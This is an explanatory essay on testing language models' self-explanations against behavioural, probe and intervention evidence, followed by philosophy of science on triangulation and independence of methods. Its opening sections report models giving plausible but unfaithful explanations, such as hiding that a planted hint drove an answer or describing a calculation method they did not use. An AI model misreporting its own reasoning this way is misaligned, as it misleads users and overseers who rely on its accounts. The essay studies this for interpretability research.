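# Testing a language model's self-explanations with behavioural, representational and causal evidence

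## What a self-explanation claims and how it can be checked

A self-explanation is a language model's own statement of why it produced an output or what internal state it is in. Models produce these statements readily and fluently, and people rely on them to debug a system or decide whether to trust an answer. But the statements can be false, so researchers check them against other evidence: how the model behaves when its input changes, what its internal activity encodes, and what happens to its output when someone alters that activity. These methods are fallible too, so it matters what one can conclude when several of them agree.

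Suppose a user asks a model which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Saturn, (C) Jupiter or (D) Neptune. The user includes a hint above the question: "A colleague who teaches astronomy thinks it is (B)." The model answers (B). When the user asks why, the model replies that Saturn is a gas giant that completes a rotation in under eleven hours. This is true, but Jupiter's day is shorter. When the user deletes the hint and asks the question again in a fresh conversation, the model answers (C). The hint changed the model's answer, but the model's explanation didn't mention it.

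A planted sentence of this sort is a cue. Because the experimenter put it there, they know one cause of the answer before asking for an explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) used nearly this design, with a sentence that attributed a wrong option to a domain expert, and found that the cue strongly influenced the answers but the explanations seldom mentioned it.

### Why an explanation can miss the cause

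A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, running a computation called a forward pass over the text so far to produce each one. When the model picks (B), that text contains the cue and the question. By the time it explains the choice, the text also contains the answer and the user's "why", so the explanation comes from further computation on a longer text. The model can still use the cue and intermediate results from the earlier passes, but it may not use either. It could construct a plausible reason from "(B)" alone, as a student could defend an answer that somebody else gave. Eftekharizadeh's internal experiments exploit this. They work by inserting the cued option into the text as the model's answer, whatever the model would have picked, and then asking the model why it chose that option.

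An explanation that omits the cue is therefore ambiguous. The computation that produced the explanation may never have involved the cue, or the cue may have shaped the explanation without appearing in it. Eftekharizadeh looks inside the model because the transcript reads the same in both cases.

Models also give false self-explanations when nobody has planted anything. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a version of Claude, the company's own model, adds 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel paths, one that approximates the sum and one that determines its last digit. When they asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic tentatively suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing the sums. If that is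 right, the model will tend to describe the human method whenever its own is different.

People do something similar. *Introspection, psychology of* (Von Eckhardt, 2017) reports that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson held that people who explain the processes behind their responses rely on an implicit common-sense theory and do not introspect at all. Their best-known evidence is a 1977 study in which shoppers gave reasons for choosing among identical stockings. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics have interpreted this study unfairly, blaming introspection for failing to find the causes of a decision when its proper target was the deciding itself.

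### Claims about causes, states and dispositions

That objection matters for models as well, because self-explanations make claims of different kinds, and different facts make them true.

The explanation "I chose (B) because Saturn spins fast" is a claim about causes. It implies something about what would have happened otherwise, which an outsider can test. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked a model whether an applicant with a biology degree suited a senior programming job. When the model answered no, they asked it for a minimal edit to the résumé that would change the answer to yes. It replaced the biology degree with one in computer science. They then submitted the edited résumé in a separate session, since in the same conversation the model might have answered yes only because the earlier request asked for that answer.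 The model answered yes, so the explanation passed this test.

Causal claims can also be partly right. Saturn's fast rotation may well have helped lead the model to choose (B) over (A), and the model might not have followed the colleague's advice if the colleague had named Earth. But rotation cannot explain why the model chose Saturn over Jupiter. A verdict on the explanation therefore needs to state which option (B) is being compared with.

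"I am uncertain" is a claim about a present state. Such claims fit the philosophical sense of introspection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes as a means of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states. Some reports of a model's states can be checked against a log of its computation. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to report which "expert" ranked highest at a given layer, where experts are the sub-networks among which certain models route each token. Uncertainty can be checked in nearly the same way, at least if it means the spread of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. No such log exists for "I am happy", and researchers must first decide what inside the model would count as happiness.

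State claims are also hard to check because asking about a state may change it. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate states such as happiness from 0 to 9 during conversations, and took internal readings of the same states before and after each rating question. The question shifted the readings, and the ratings followed the later reading much more closely than the earlier one. A rating might therefore be a fair report of the state the question helped to produce, but a poor report of the earlier state the researcher wanted to measure.

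"I don't give in when a user pushes back" is a claim about a general disposition. A single conversation can't verify it, because it concerns how often the model would behave this way across many situations. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured such rates on nine behavioural evaluations and compared them with the models' own predictions. Even when a model was given the exact test items, its predictions correlated with its measured behaviour at only 0.24. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with that behaviour about as well, at 0.28. A dispositional claim can therefore be partly true because the model has general knowledge of how AI assistants behave, even if it has no knowledge of itself in particular.

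### Faithful and plausible, before and after

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, call an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model. The Saturn reply is plausible and unfaithful. "I picked (B) because the sentence above recommended it" would have been faithful, and would have struck most readers as lazy. Neither property is the same as being true of the world: every astronomical statement in the Saturn reply is correct. (For claims about states and dispositions, where no output needs explaining, "accurate" is the better word.)

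Agarwal and colleagues argue that the way developers train models favours plausibility. Models learn from human writing and then from human ratings of their replies, and a rater can tell whether an explanation is convincing but not whether it matches the model's computation. Sun (2026) stresses in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers have no observable ground truth for a model's reasoning, so they assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions.

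It also matters when the explanation comes. Sun writes the order of events as a pair of sampling steps. Let *x* be the question, *y* the answer and *z* an explanation given afterwards:

*y* ~ p(*y* | *x*), then *z* ~ p(*z* | *x*, *y*)

The model draws an answer given the question, then an explanation given the question and the answer. In chain-of-thought reasoning, where the model writes out steps *r* before it commits itself, the order runs the other way:

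*r* ~ p(*r* | *x*), then *y* ~ p(*y* | *x*, *r*)

In this second arrangement, the written steps are part of the input to the answer and can be among its causes. An explanation given after the answer cannot cause it and can at best report its causes. Steps that can cause the answer are not necessarily faithful, though. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a hard calculation with a hint about the result, and sometimes saw it work backwards from the hint to intermediate steps that would lead to that result. The reply about Saturn belongs to the first arrangement, and a test built for one arrangement may not suit the other. Eftekharizadeh switched off the "thinking" mode of some models because it would have turned a report after the fact into fresh reasoning.

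### Looking inside the model

A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which it passes through successive stages of processing called layers. The numbers it computes for a particular text are its activations. Changing a word in the text changes the activations but not the model's weights, which were set in training. In the planet question, the token "Saturn" has one list of activations after the fifth layer and another after the twentieth. Each layer adds its output to a running list called the residual stream. An early layer might add that "Saturn" names a planet, and a later one that somebody has recommended it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model in which this list has about 4,000 entries.

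A two-entry example shows how researchers use the residual stream. Suppose the residual stream at some token is *h* = (3, 4). A direction in activation space is one way this list can vary, and it is written as another list of the same length, such as *v* = (1, 0). Suppose the model represents "the colleague favours Saturn" along this direction. Researchers measure how far *h* lies along *v* by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products, which gives 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3.

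A probe is a small predictor that a researcher trains to read a property from the activations. The simplest kind is little more than this sum. To build one for happiness, Martorell and Bianchi had a model answer the same neutral questions twice, once instructed to be happy and once instructed to be sad. They averaged the activations in each condition, and the difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gave the direction. A high score on a new text then counts as a sign of the happy state. Geiping cautions that such a score is itself an interpretation, which the probe's makers have calibrated on data.

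Ablation, activation patching and steering are all activation interventions. In ablation, researchers remove part of the activation. Removing the part of *h* that lies along *v* leaves (0, 4), and if the model now answers Jupiter, that part mattered to the choice. Researchers also ablate whole components of a layer. Activation patching replaces activations with those from another run. Li and colleagues give the example of running a model on "Paris is the capital of", overwriting the activations at one place with those from "Rome is the capital of", and checking whether the continuation changes, say from France to Italy. Steering adds a direction, multiplied by some strength. With strength 2, *h* becomes (5, 4), and the model should lean further towards the colleague's view. When Anthropic's researchers injected the concept "green" at the point where Claude was preparing to end a line of verse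 on "rabbit", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

Researchers use these tools to gather three kinds of evidence about a self-explanation. Behavioural evidence comes from changing the model's input and recording its output, as the user did by deleting the colleague's sentence. Representational evidence comes from probes, which might show that the activations carry the colleague's opinion when the model answers or when it explains. Causal evidence, in the narrow sense, comes from activation interventions, in which researchers alter those activations and see whether the answer or the explanation changes. Eftekharizadeh insists on distinguishing representational from causal evidence, since a model can represent a fact without using it.

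### Hypothesis or witness

So far the self-explanation has been the thing under test, but researchers can also use it as evidence. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is uncertain may ask it, use a probe, and measure how much its answers vary when the question is repeated, treating the model's report as one source of evidence among several. Both uses are legitimate. Eftekharizadeh's experiments test self-explanations, whereas Martorell and Bianchi examined a common practice of using them as evidence, in which researchers read numeric ratings as measurements. It is easy to slip from one use to the other, and "agreement" means something different in each.

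Suppose all three kinds of evidence agree in the planet case: deleting the cue changes the answer, a probe finds the colleague's opinion in the activations when the model answers, and ablating the corresponding direction changes the answer back to Jupiter. If the hypothesis is "the explanation is faithful", the three methods agree that it is false. If the hypothesis is "the cue produced the answer" and the explanation is treated as further evidence about it, the same results are a case of discordance, because the three methods support the hypothesis and the explanation conflicts with it. Even "conflicts" may be too strong, because the model only left the cue out of its explanation and did not deny following it.

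The roles also differ in what a researcher may count as evidence. A researcher testing whether an explanation is faithful cannot use the explanation itself as evidence that it is. This mistake is harder to spot when it is indirect, as when a laboratory checks a new probe by seeing whether its scores match what models say about themselves, and later cites the probe as confirmation of those self-reports.

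A self-explanation is evidence about what happened inside the model only if the two are connected. If the model would have cited Saturn's rotation whether or not the cue influenced its answer, the citation is no evidence about the cue. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) therefore requires a causal connection between the internal state and the content of the report. Accuracy alone does not establish that connection. In an example from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model may correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a stricter test, under which a model introspects only if the process behind its report is more reliable than any process that an outsider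 without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation. The dispositional predictions that Blandfort and Pawar collected look weak by that standard, because a separate model given the target's measured record predicted the target's behaviour better than the target did from the same record.

A self-explanation is a hypothesis to test when outsiders can check it, but it might still serve as testimony when they cannot. Geiping discusses a proposal by Ethan Perez and Robert Long to train models on questions about themselves that outsiders can verify, in the hope that the resulting reliability will carry over to questions that outsiders cannot. For dispositions, the early evidence is discouraging. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own behavioural record could improve its predictions of that behaviour, but the gains did not transfer broadly to other behaviours,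 and the training changed the behaviour that the model was learning to predict.

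## Why agreement between fallible methods supports a claim

Every method of checking a self-explanation can give a wrong answer. In the planet case, the model switched from Saturn to Jupiter when the user deleted the colleague's hint, but models sometimes change their answers even when the question stays the same, so the switch might have been chance. A probe that seems to read the colleague's opinion might be detecting only the word "Saturn". An ablation might change the answer only because it disrupts the activations in general. If all three methods still point to the hint, the hint probably produced the answer, because otherwise three unrelated errors would have had to happen at once.

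Philosophers of science call this inference a robustness argument, and they call the practice behind it, testing one claim with several methods that have different sources of error, triangulation. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Several methods all give the result that a claim is true.
2. Each method is more likely to give that result if the claim is true than if it is false.
3. The methods err independently: a mistake by one does not make a mistake by another more likely.
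4. Therefore, the claim is more probable given all the results than given any one of them.

Premise 2 is easy to satisfy. A method that gives a positive result only 30% of the time when the claim is true still satisfies it, as long as the method gives one less often when the claim is false. Premise 3 is much harder to establish. The conclusion is only comparative, so a few cases of methods agreeing on a false claim do not refute the argument.

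### From consilience to Perrin's atoms

The first well-known name for this idea came from the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell. In an 1840 passage reproduced in *Whewell on Inductive Reasoning*, he used the term "consilience of inductions" for cases where reasoning from quite different classes of facts leads to the same theory. His example was Newton's theory of gravitation, and he claimed to know of no case in which consilience had supported a hypothesis that later proved false. He explained in a later passage, quoted in *Consilience*, that "No accident could give rise to such an extraordinary coincidence." According to Coko's comparison of nineteenth-century views, however, John Stuart Mill did not think that explaining different classes of facts was an argument for a hypothesis's truth. Physicists have since replaced Newton's theory with Einstein's, so Whewell's example no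 longer justifies his certainty.

Whewell was concerned with a theory that explains many phenomena. In *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016) distinguish this from the narrower task of using several methods to find out whether a single phenomenon is real or an artefact of one method. "The hint changed the answer" is a claim about a single phenomenon, so researchers can try to establish it without a general theory of how language models work.

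The standard example is the French physicist Jean Perrin's work on Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of a substance. In the early twentieth century, he compared estimates from Brownian motion (the jitter of tiny particles suspended in a liquid), the blue of the sky, radioactive decay and several other phenomena, and found that they roughly agreed. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, quote the philosopher Wesley Salmon as saying that such agreement "would be miraculous if matter were not composed of molecules and atoms".

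The variety of Perrin's evidence matters more than the amount. If Brownian motion occurs in several kinds of pollen, it is not peculiar to one plant. But a vital force present in all pollen would produce the same result, and so might some effect of the liquid used to suspend every sample. Kuorikoski and Marchionni therefore regard varying the pollen as a limited check, and Perrin's whole range of experiments as the better model of triangulation.

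### Traits and methods

The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned the argument into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They started from the observation that a test score reflects both the trait the test is meant to measure and the form of the test. For example, some people tend to tick "agree" whatever the statement, so their scores on two questionnaires may correlate even though the questionnaires concern unrelated traits. A researcher with two measures of one trait therefore cannot tell whether the measures agree because of the trait or because of something the methods share.

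Their solution was to measure several traits, each by several methods, and to compare all the correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. This is part of an invented example from their paper:

| | Trait A, method 1 | Trait B, method 1 | Trait A, method 2 | Trait B, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait A, method 1 | (0.89) | | | |
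| Trait B, method 1 | 0.51 | (0.89) | | |
| Trait A, method 2 | 0.57 | 0.22 | (0.93) | |
| Trait B, method 2 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.68 | (0.94) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how closely two measurements of the same trait agree when they are made in nearly the same way. The two figures of 0.57 show how closely different methods agree about the same trait. If these two figures are high enough, the measures have convergent validity.

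Measures of different traits should also differ, a property called discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske give three tests of it. First, the 0.57 should exceed the correlation between different traits under different methods, which is 0.22, and it does. Second, it should exceed the correlation between different traits under the same method. It does for method 1 (0.51) but not for method 2 (0.68), so scores from method 2 depend a good deal on the method itself. Third, the traits should correlate with one another in the same pattern whichever methods are used. In the full example, A and B always correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a third trait.

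Real measures often did worse. In data on schoolchildren from 1934, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings may have recorded little more than whom the children liked. In a test of "social intelligence", the subtests on memory, comprehension and vocabulary correlated with one another at between 0.23 and 0.31. They generally correlated at least as strongly with subtests of mental alertness, so the test gave no sign of measuring a separate ability.

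The same could happen with a language model. Suppose researchers ask a model to rate its happiness and its confidence, train a probe for each state, and find that the happiness ratings track the happiness probe. If the happiness ratings track the confidence probe equally well, the agreement may only show that both methods respond to the generally positive tone of the conversation. The researchers could not detect this if they had measured only happiness.

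Campbell and Fiske acknowledged that the line between trait and method depends on the researcher's purpose. For example, some testers treat a readiness to agree with anything as a nuisance, while others study it. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the matrix's original correlations mix real relationships with measurement error and come with no formal significance tests. Psychologists responded with more elaborate statistical models, but these often fail to produce usable estimates, even on data simulated to suit them. Marsh and colleagues propose keeping the original comparisons but applying them to correlations corrected for measurement error, with a formal test for each.

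### Agreement between models

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, argued that scientists reason this way well beyond measurement. They look for results that hold when the sense organ, experimental procedure or theoretical assumption changes. They then determine how far the agreement extends and try to explain where it fails. He also named the main danger, "illusory robustness", which arises when people wrongly assume their methods are independent.

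Part of his case concerns chains of reasoning. If each step in a derivation has the same probability *p* of error, and the errors are independent, a derivation of *m* steps is sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. With ten steps and a 5% chance of error at each, that is about 0.60. Suppose someone reaches the same result by three such derivations that share no steps. The probability that all three are faulty is 0.40³, or about 0.06. The result is therefore fairly secure, with a 94% chance that at least one derivation is sound, even though each alone has only a 60% chance.

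Wimsatt took the word "robust" from the biologist Richard Levins, who was writing about mathematical models of populations. Every such model contains false simplifications, so Levins recommended studying a problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. If the models all give similar results, those results probably do not depend on the particular simplifications.

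Agreement between models differs from agreement between measurements, however. Perrin's estimates came from measurements, and molecules could have caused them to agree. A model's result follows from its assumptions, so several models can agree without anyone having made an observation. Stegenga and Menon report that Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised Levins's method for this reason, as a non-empirical form of confirmation. The criticism seems right if the aim is to confirm a claim about the world. The models can still show which assumption a result depends on, but not whether that assumption holds. Likewise, if three simplified models of a language model's computation all predict that it will follow a colleague's hint, researchers still have to run the language model to find out whether it does.

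### The product rule

For measurements, probability theory shows how much agreement adds. Let *H* be the claim and *E*₁ a positive result from the first method. The likelihood ratio of *E*₁ compares how probable the result is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

LR(*E*₁) = P(*E*₁ | *H*) / P(*E*₁ | not-*H*)

Premise 2 amounts to saying that this ratio is greater than 1 for each method. Premise 3 becomes a condition called conditional probabilistic independence: once the truth or falsity of the claim is given, one result does not change the probability of the other. For two methods, this means that

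P(*E*₁ and *E*₂ | *H*) = P(*E*₁ | *H*) × P(*E*₂ | *H*)

P(*E*₁ and *E*₂ | not-*H*) = P(*E*₁ | not-*H*) × P(*E*₂ | not-*H*)

Dividing the first line by the second gives

LR(*E*₁ and *E*₂) = LR(*E*₁) × LR(*E*₂)

Stegenga and Menon use this derivation to show why the ideal robustness argument works. If both ratios are greater than 1, their product is greater than either, so the two results together support the claim more than either does alone. The methods must be independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. If they tend to make the same mistake when it is false, the denominator does not split into two factors and the rule fails.

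To turn the ratio into a probability, one first multiplies it by the prior odds, the odds of the claim before any results. In an example with invented numbers, a researcher starts by giving a probability of 0.3 to the claim that the hint produced the answer. Each of three methods gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, and the methods are conditionally independent. Each positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the prior odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43.

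| Positive results | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| One | 4 | 1.71 | 0.63 |
| Two | 16 | 6.86 | 0.87 |
| Three | 64 | 27.43 | 0.96 |

One positive result leaves the researcher only a little better than undecided, while three make the claim very likely.

The results can be related under this condition. In this example, the researcher initially gives the second method a 0.38 probability of a positive result. After a positive result from the first method, that probability rises to 0.58 because the claim has become more likely. Similarly, two good thermometers in the same room agree because they measure the same temperature. The condition rules out only a connection between the readings that would remain if one already knew the temperature.

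### Coincidence or control of errors

Salmon's remark about miracles suggests one reason to trust agreement between methods. They would hardly ever agree by chance, so the truth of the claim best explains their agreement. Salmon illustrated this with witnesses to a crime who independently give the same account of a suspect's clothes and the licence number of his cab. Hudson (2026) develops the example in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science* before attacking it. A licence plate with six characters, each a letter or a digit, has about 2.2 billion possibilities. Two people guessing at random would almost never name the same one, so their agreement needs an explanation even if neither is a good witness.

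The product rule shows why this case is so favourable. There are very many wrong answers, so the witnesses are unlikely to give the same one. Perrin had a similar advantage because his methods yielded numbers that could easily have been far apart. A test of a self-explanation often ends in a yes or no, so methods that are wrong about the same claim must give the same wrong answer. In the constructed example, all three methods would wrongly give a positive result for about one in 125 false claims, which is rare but can happen by chance.

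The no-miracles rationale considers only two explanations for agreement, truth and chance. Hudson imagines a trick licence plate on which the driver can display false characters. The witnesses would then all agree on the wrong characters because of the trick, not by chance. Kuorikoski and Marchionni similarly point out that methods may agree because they share a mistaken assumption. Showing that the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance does not exclude this possibility.

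In their own rationale, each method's readings result from both the phenomenon and the method's own disturbances and biases. If the disturbances and biases of different methods are unrelated, only the phenomenon connects the readings, so anyone who already knew the truth about it could learn nothing about one reading from another. The product rule needs this condition. Agreement therefore deserves trust to the extent that investigators have reason to think the methods do not share errors. They can ignore common factors that nobody thinks could produce readings that mimic the phenomenon, such as the oxygen that all scientists breathe.

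This rationale gives more practical guidance than the first, because it implies that researchers should look for a method that is not prone to the same error. Kuorikoski and Marchionni apply it to a dispute in economics. In laboratory games, people share money with strangers and pay to punish unfair players. They may care about fairness, or they may be trying to play "correctly" in an artificial situation. Scanning their brains during the same game does not help much, since an emotion caused by the laboratory would show up in the scan too. Changing the game would help more, as would giving players a substance such as oxytocin that directly affects their emotional responses.

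Kuorikoski and Marchionni would also ask the players why they acted as they did. They think it unlikely that players would report anger at unfairness if something else had driven them. Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests that this view is optimistic even for people, and for language models the accuracy of such reports is itself in doubt.

### Hudson's objection

Hudson denies that agreement between different methods has any special value. Kuorikoski and Marchionni summarise his earlier book's argument as a dilemma: if one method is reliable, scientists do not need the others, and if none is reliable, adding more unreliable ones does not help. On his reading of the history, scientists who seem to rely on agreement are instead checking the reliability of a primary method, a practice he calls calibration. He reads even Perrin's work this way. The 2026 article similarly argues that someone with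 a reliable way to prove a claim has little reason to try a less reliable one.

Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply, without addressing the history, that the dilemma treats reliability as all or nothing. More constructed numbers support them. Suppose a good method gives a positive result with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. If the claim starts with a probability of 0.3, one positive result raises it to 0.89. A second positive result, from one of the weaker methods in the table, raises it to 0.97, reducing the remaining doubt from 11% to 3%. For barely informative methods, the two probabilities might be 0.55 and 0.45. Seven independent positive results from such methods have a combined likelihood ratio of about 4, as much as one result from a method in the table. Hudson is right about methods that carry no information, because each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and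 the combined ratio is therefore also 1.

Hudson also argued in 2026 that if conditional independence were all that mattered, a scientist could raise the probability of a claim as high as it will go by repeating the same procedure with trivial changes. He says this would be absurd and would make variety pointless. He assumes that trivially different procedures are conditionally independent if the claim is true. But conditional independence must also hold if the claim is false, and a biased procedure violates it in that case. For example, if a probe always responds to the word "Saturn" and wrongly reports the colleague's opinion once, it will do so on every repetition, so later runs add no evidence.

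Kuorikoski and Marchionni had already answered an earlier version of this argument. They say that repeating one method can satisfy the condition, and is sensible, if the method has no systematic error. For example, someone who wants to know the average height of a population should take more random samples and doesn't need a second kind of ruler. Using different methods is valuable because investigators are seldom sure that a method is unbiased. Hudson suggests that common causes may be the source of the problem, but he does not address Kuorikoski and Marchionni's reply in his article.

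He also objects that agreement does not guarantee truth. He imagines three people in the sixteenth century who wrongly believe, for different reasons, that the Sun circles the Earth: one trusts the Church, one finds Copernicus unconvincing and one has read Ptolemy. This does not contradict Kuorikoski and Marchionni, who claim only that triangulation makes inferences more reliable. The example also seems weak by the standard of premises 2 and 3, because the Church's teaching, Ptolemy's system and the resistance to Copernicus all drew on the Sun's apparent movement across the sky, which would look the same whether the Sun moved or the Earth turned.

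Hudson instead proposes what he calls a coherence argument. He says scientists should use different methods to establish different properties of a thing, as when a sweet taste, a white interior and a crunchy texture together suggest that it is an apple. This is good advice, but it is closer to the robustness argument than he allows. In Stegenga and Menon's ideal case, a hypothesis has several different consequences and scientists gather separate evidence for each. If the hypothesis is "this is an apple", the taste and the texture can be two of those consequences. Hudson stresses that such properties depend on one another, but the results in the constructed example also depend on one another until one knows whether the claim is true.

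Scientists can still use agreement to calibrate their methods, because it can be evidence about the methods as well as about the world. Kuorikoski and Marchionni hold that its effect depends on what was in doubt beforehand. The more scientists already know about the reliability of their methods, the more agreement supports the result, but if they are surer of the result, agreement mainly supports the methods. A second result can also serve as a backup if an assumption behind the first turns out to be false. But scientists should not use a single agreement to raise their estimate of a method's reliability and then cite that higher estimate as further support for the same result.

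## What it takes for methods to be independent

The robustness argument needs methods that err independently. But when scientists defend the independence of two methods, they seldom mention probabilities. They usually point out that the methods use different instruments or rest on different theories. Stegenga and Menon argue that such differences do not guarantee the probabilistic condition behind the product rule, although many philosophers have assumed that they do. A third kind of independence concerns the errors themselves. The three conditions are:

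- Ontic independence: the methods rely on different materials, assumptions or theories.
- Conditional probabilistic independence: once the truth or falsity of the claim is given, one result does not change the probability of the other.
- Reliability independence: an error or bias in one method does not make an error in the other more likely.

### Different materials and theories

The philosopher Ian Hacking defended ontic independence with the example of microscopes. He argued that biologists can trust what they see if different kinds of microscope show it, because the processes behind the images are "essentially unrelated chunks of physics". If a structure appears under both a light microscope and an electron microscope, it is unlikely to be an artefact of either instrument's physics.

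Stegenga and Menon doubt that any two methods in real science rely on entirely separate theories, but they do not think the argument requires them to. Two instruments may both depend on wave optics, which is harmless because wave optics is well established. Shared assumptions are a problem when they might be false. An inferential bottleneck is an assumption, material or procedure on which several lines of evidence depend. If a bottleneck undermines the apparent support from agreement, the result is pseudorobustness.

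Their first example is the mesosome, a new structure that cell biologists reported inside *Bacillus* bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s. Fitz-James, who named it in 1960, had preserved the cells with several fixation techniques and observed the structure under both light and electron microscopes. He also claimed to have seen it in living bacteria, using a special stain. Biochemists later purified mesosomes from several species, and research into their function continued into the 1970s. Most scientists eventually concluded that mesosomes were artefacts, partly because of new methods of fixing bacteria.

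Stegenga and Menon blame the mistake on a shared technique for preparing the samples. If the preparation created the mesosomes, every microscope would show them. This explains well why the microscopes agreed, but it fits the other evidence less well, since Stegenga and Menon themselves report that Fitz-James used several fixation techniques and also reported mesosomes in living cells. Hudson takes the episode as support for his own view, because he thinks the scientists trusted one method they considered more reliable over the agreement of many.

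The second example ended differently. Biologists knew that if they injected mice with a dead virulent strain of pneumococcus and a live harmless one, the live bacteria became virulent. The change was possibly hereditary, so the substance that caused it might be what genes are made of. Most biologists expected a protein, because they thought of DNA as a repetitive structural molecule. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty isolated the substance and reported six kinds of evidence that it was DNA:

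- its chemical composition was close to the theoretical values for DNA;
- enzymes that break down protein and RNA had no effect on it;
- an enzyme that breaks down DNA inactivated it;
- it absorbed ultraviolet light as DNA does;
- it moved in an electric field as DNA does;
- its molecular weight was typical of DNA.

Critics replied that the sample was probably impure and that a trace of protein was the real cause. The chemical tests of the time could miss up to 5% protein, and a covering of nucleic acid might have protected that protein from the enzymes. All six tests used the same purified substance, so one impurity could have made all six results misleading.

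Biologists now accept Avery's conclusion, but an argument can have the fault of pseudorobustness even if its conclusion is true. In 1944, six tests on one doubtful sample supported the conclusion less than they would have if each had used a sample purified in a different way.

Stegenga and Menon illustrate the fault with a diagram called a Bayesian network. Arrows run from the claim to its testable consequences, and from each consequence to a result. Arrows also run from the assumptions behind each method to its result. If the only route between two results passes through the claim, the results are conditionally independent given the claim, and the product rule holds. A doubtful assumption with arrows to both results creates a second route that bypasses the claim.

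### Two clues that count against each other

Removing every bottleneck is still not enough. In an invented murder case from Stegenga and Menon, half the suspects come from La Jolla, in California. The detective finds a blond hair and some type A blood, both of which must be the murderer's. The techniques for analysing hair and blood have no substantive assumptions in common, so the two clues are ontically independent. If there are 100 suspects, all equally likely to be guilty, the percentages in the example give these numbers:

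| | From La Jolla | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair and type A blood | 10 | 20 |
| Blond hair only | 20 | 0 |
| Type A blood only | 20 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 30 |

Before any clues, the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla is 50%. The hair raises it to 60%, because 30 of the 50 blond suspects come from there. The blood alone also raises it to 60%. But only 10 of the 30 suspects with both features come from La Jolla, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%, whereas the product rule would have raised it to 69%.

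The rule fails because hair colour and blood type are related even among suspects from the same place, which conditional probabilistic independence rules out. Among the suspects from outside La Jolla, every blond has type A blood and nobody else does. A detective who knew that the murderer came from outside La Jolla could therefore tell from the murderer's hair colour whether they had type A blood.

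Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived (they suggest that a local gang might recruit by hair colour and blood type). In a second example, a little closer to ordinary life, a nurse reports that a patient is receiving one drug, and a machine reports a different drug. Each drug improves the patient's chance of survival, but the two combine into a lethal toxin. Either report alone would therefore be evidence that the patient will survive, but together they are evidence of the opposite, even though their sources are unrelated.

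One could object that the two pieces of evidence are not ontically independent because the drugs interact. Stegenga and Menon answer that this changes what ontic independence means. As philosophers normally use the term, whether two microscopes are ontically independent does not depend on what they are used to test. A condition that depends on how the evidence bears on a particular hypothesis is much more like probabilistic independence.

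Dependent results can support a conclusion more strongly than independent ones would. Suppose 25 of the 50 La Jolla suspects had both features, against only 5 of the 50 from elsewhere, and the totals for each feature stayed the same. The two clues would then raise the probability to 83%, more than the product rule predicts. Conditional probabilistic independence is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a second supporting result to add to the first.

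Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only that the claim becomes more probable, which Stegenga and Menon point out falls well short of justifying belief in it. They also doubt that experimenters can often know that the condition holds, because that would require knowing how all the relevant facts depend on one another.

### Independence of errors

Kuorikoski and Marchionni propose a condition that is easier to investigate, called reliability independence. Methods meet it if they measure the same property and their errors are unrelated, and methods that meet it also satisfy the probabilistic condition.

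This does not conflict with the murder case. Even if the laboratory identified the hair and the blood without error, the clues would still count against each other. The two analyses measure different properties, from which the detective infers a third fact, where the murderer comes from. Kuorikoski and Marchionni restrict their argument to the step from data to a phenomenon, such as from a stain to a blood type. In the later step from several phenomena to a hypothesis, results can have unrelated errors without supporting one another.

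The three kinds of independence can therefore come apart:

| Case | Ontic | Reliability | Conditional probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several microscopes, one doubtful way of preparing samples | No | No | No |
| Repeated random samples of people's heights, one accurate ruler | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hair and blood in the La Jolla case | Yes | Yes | No |

The height samples share a ruler, but an accurate ruler gives them no error to share.

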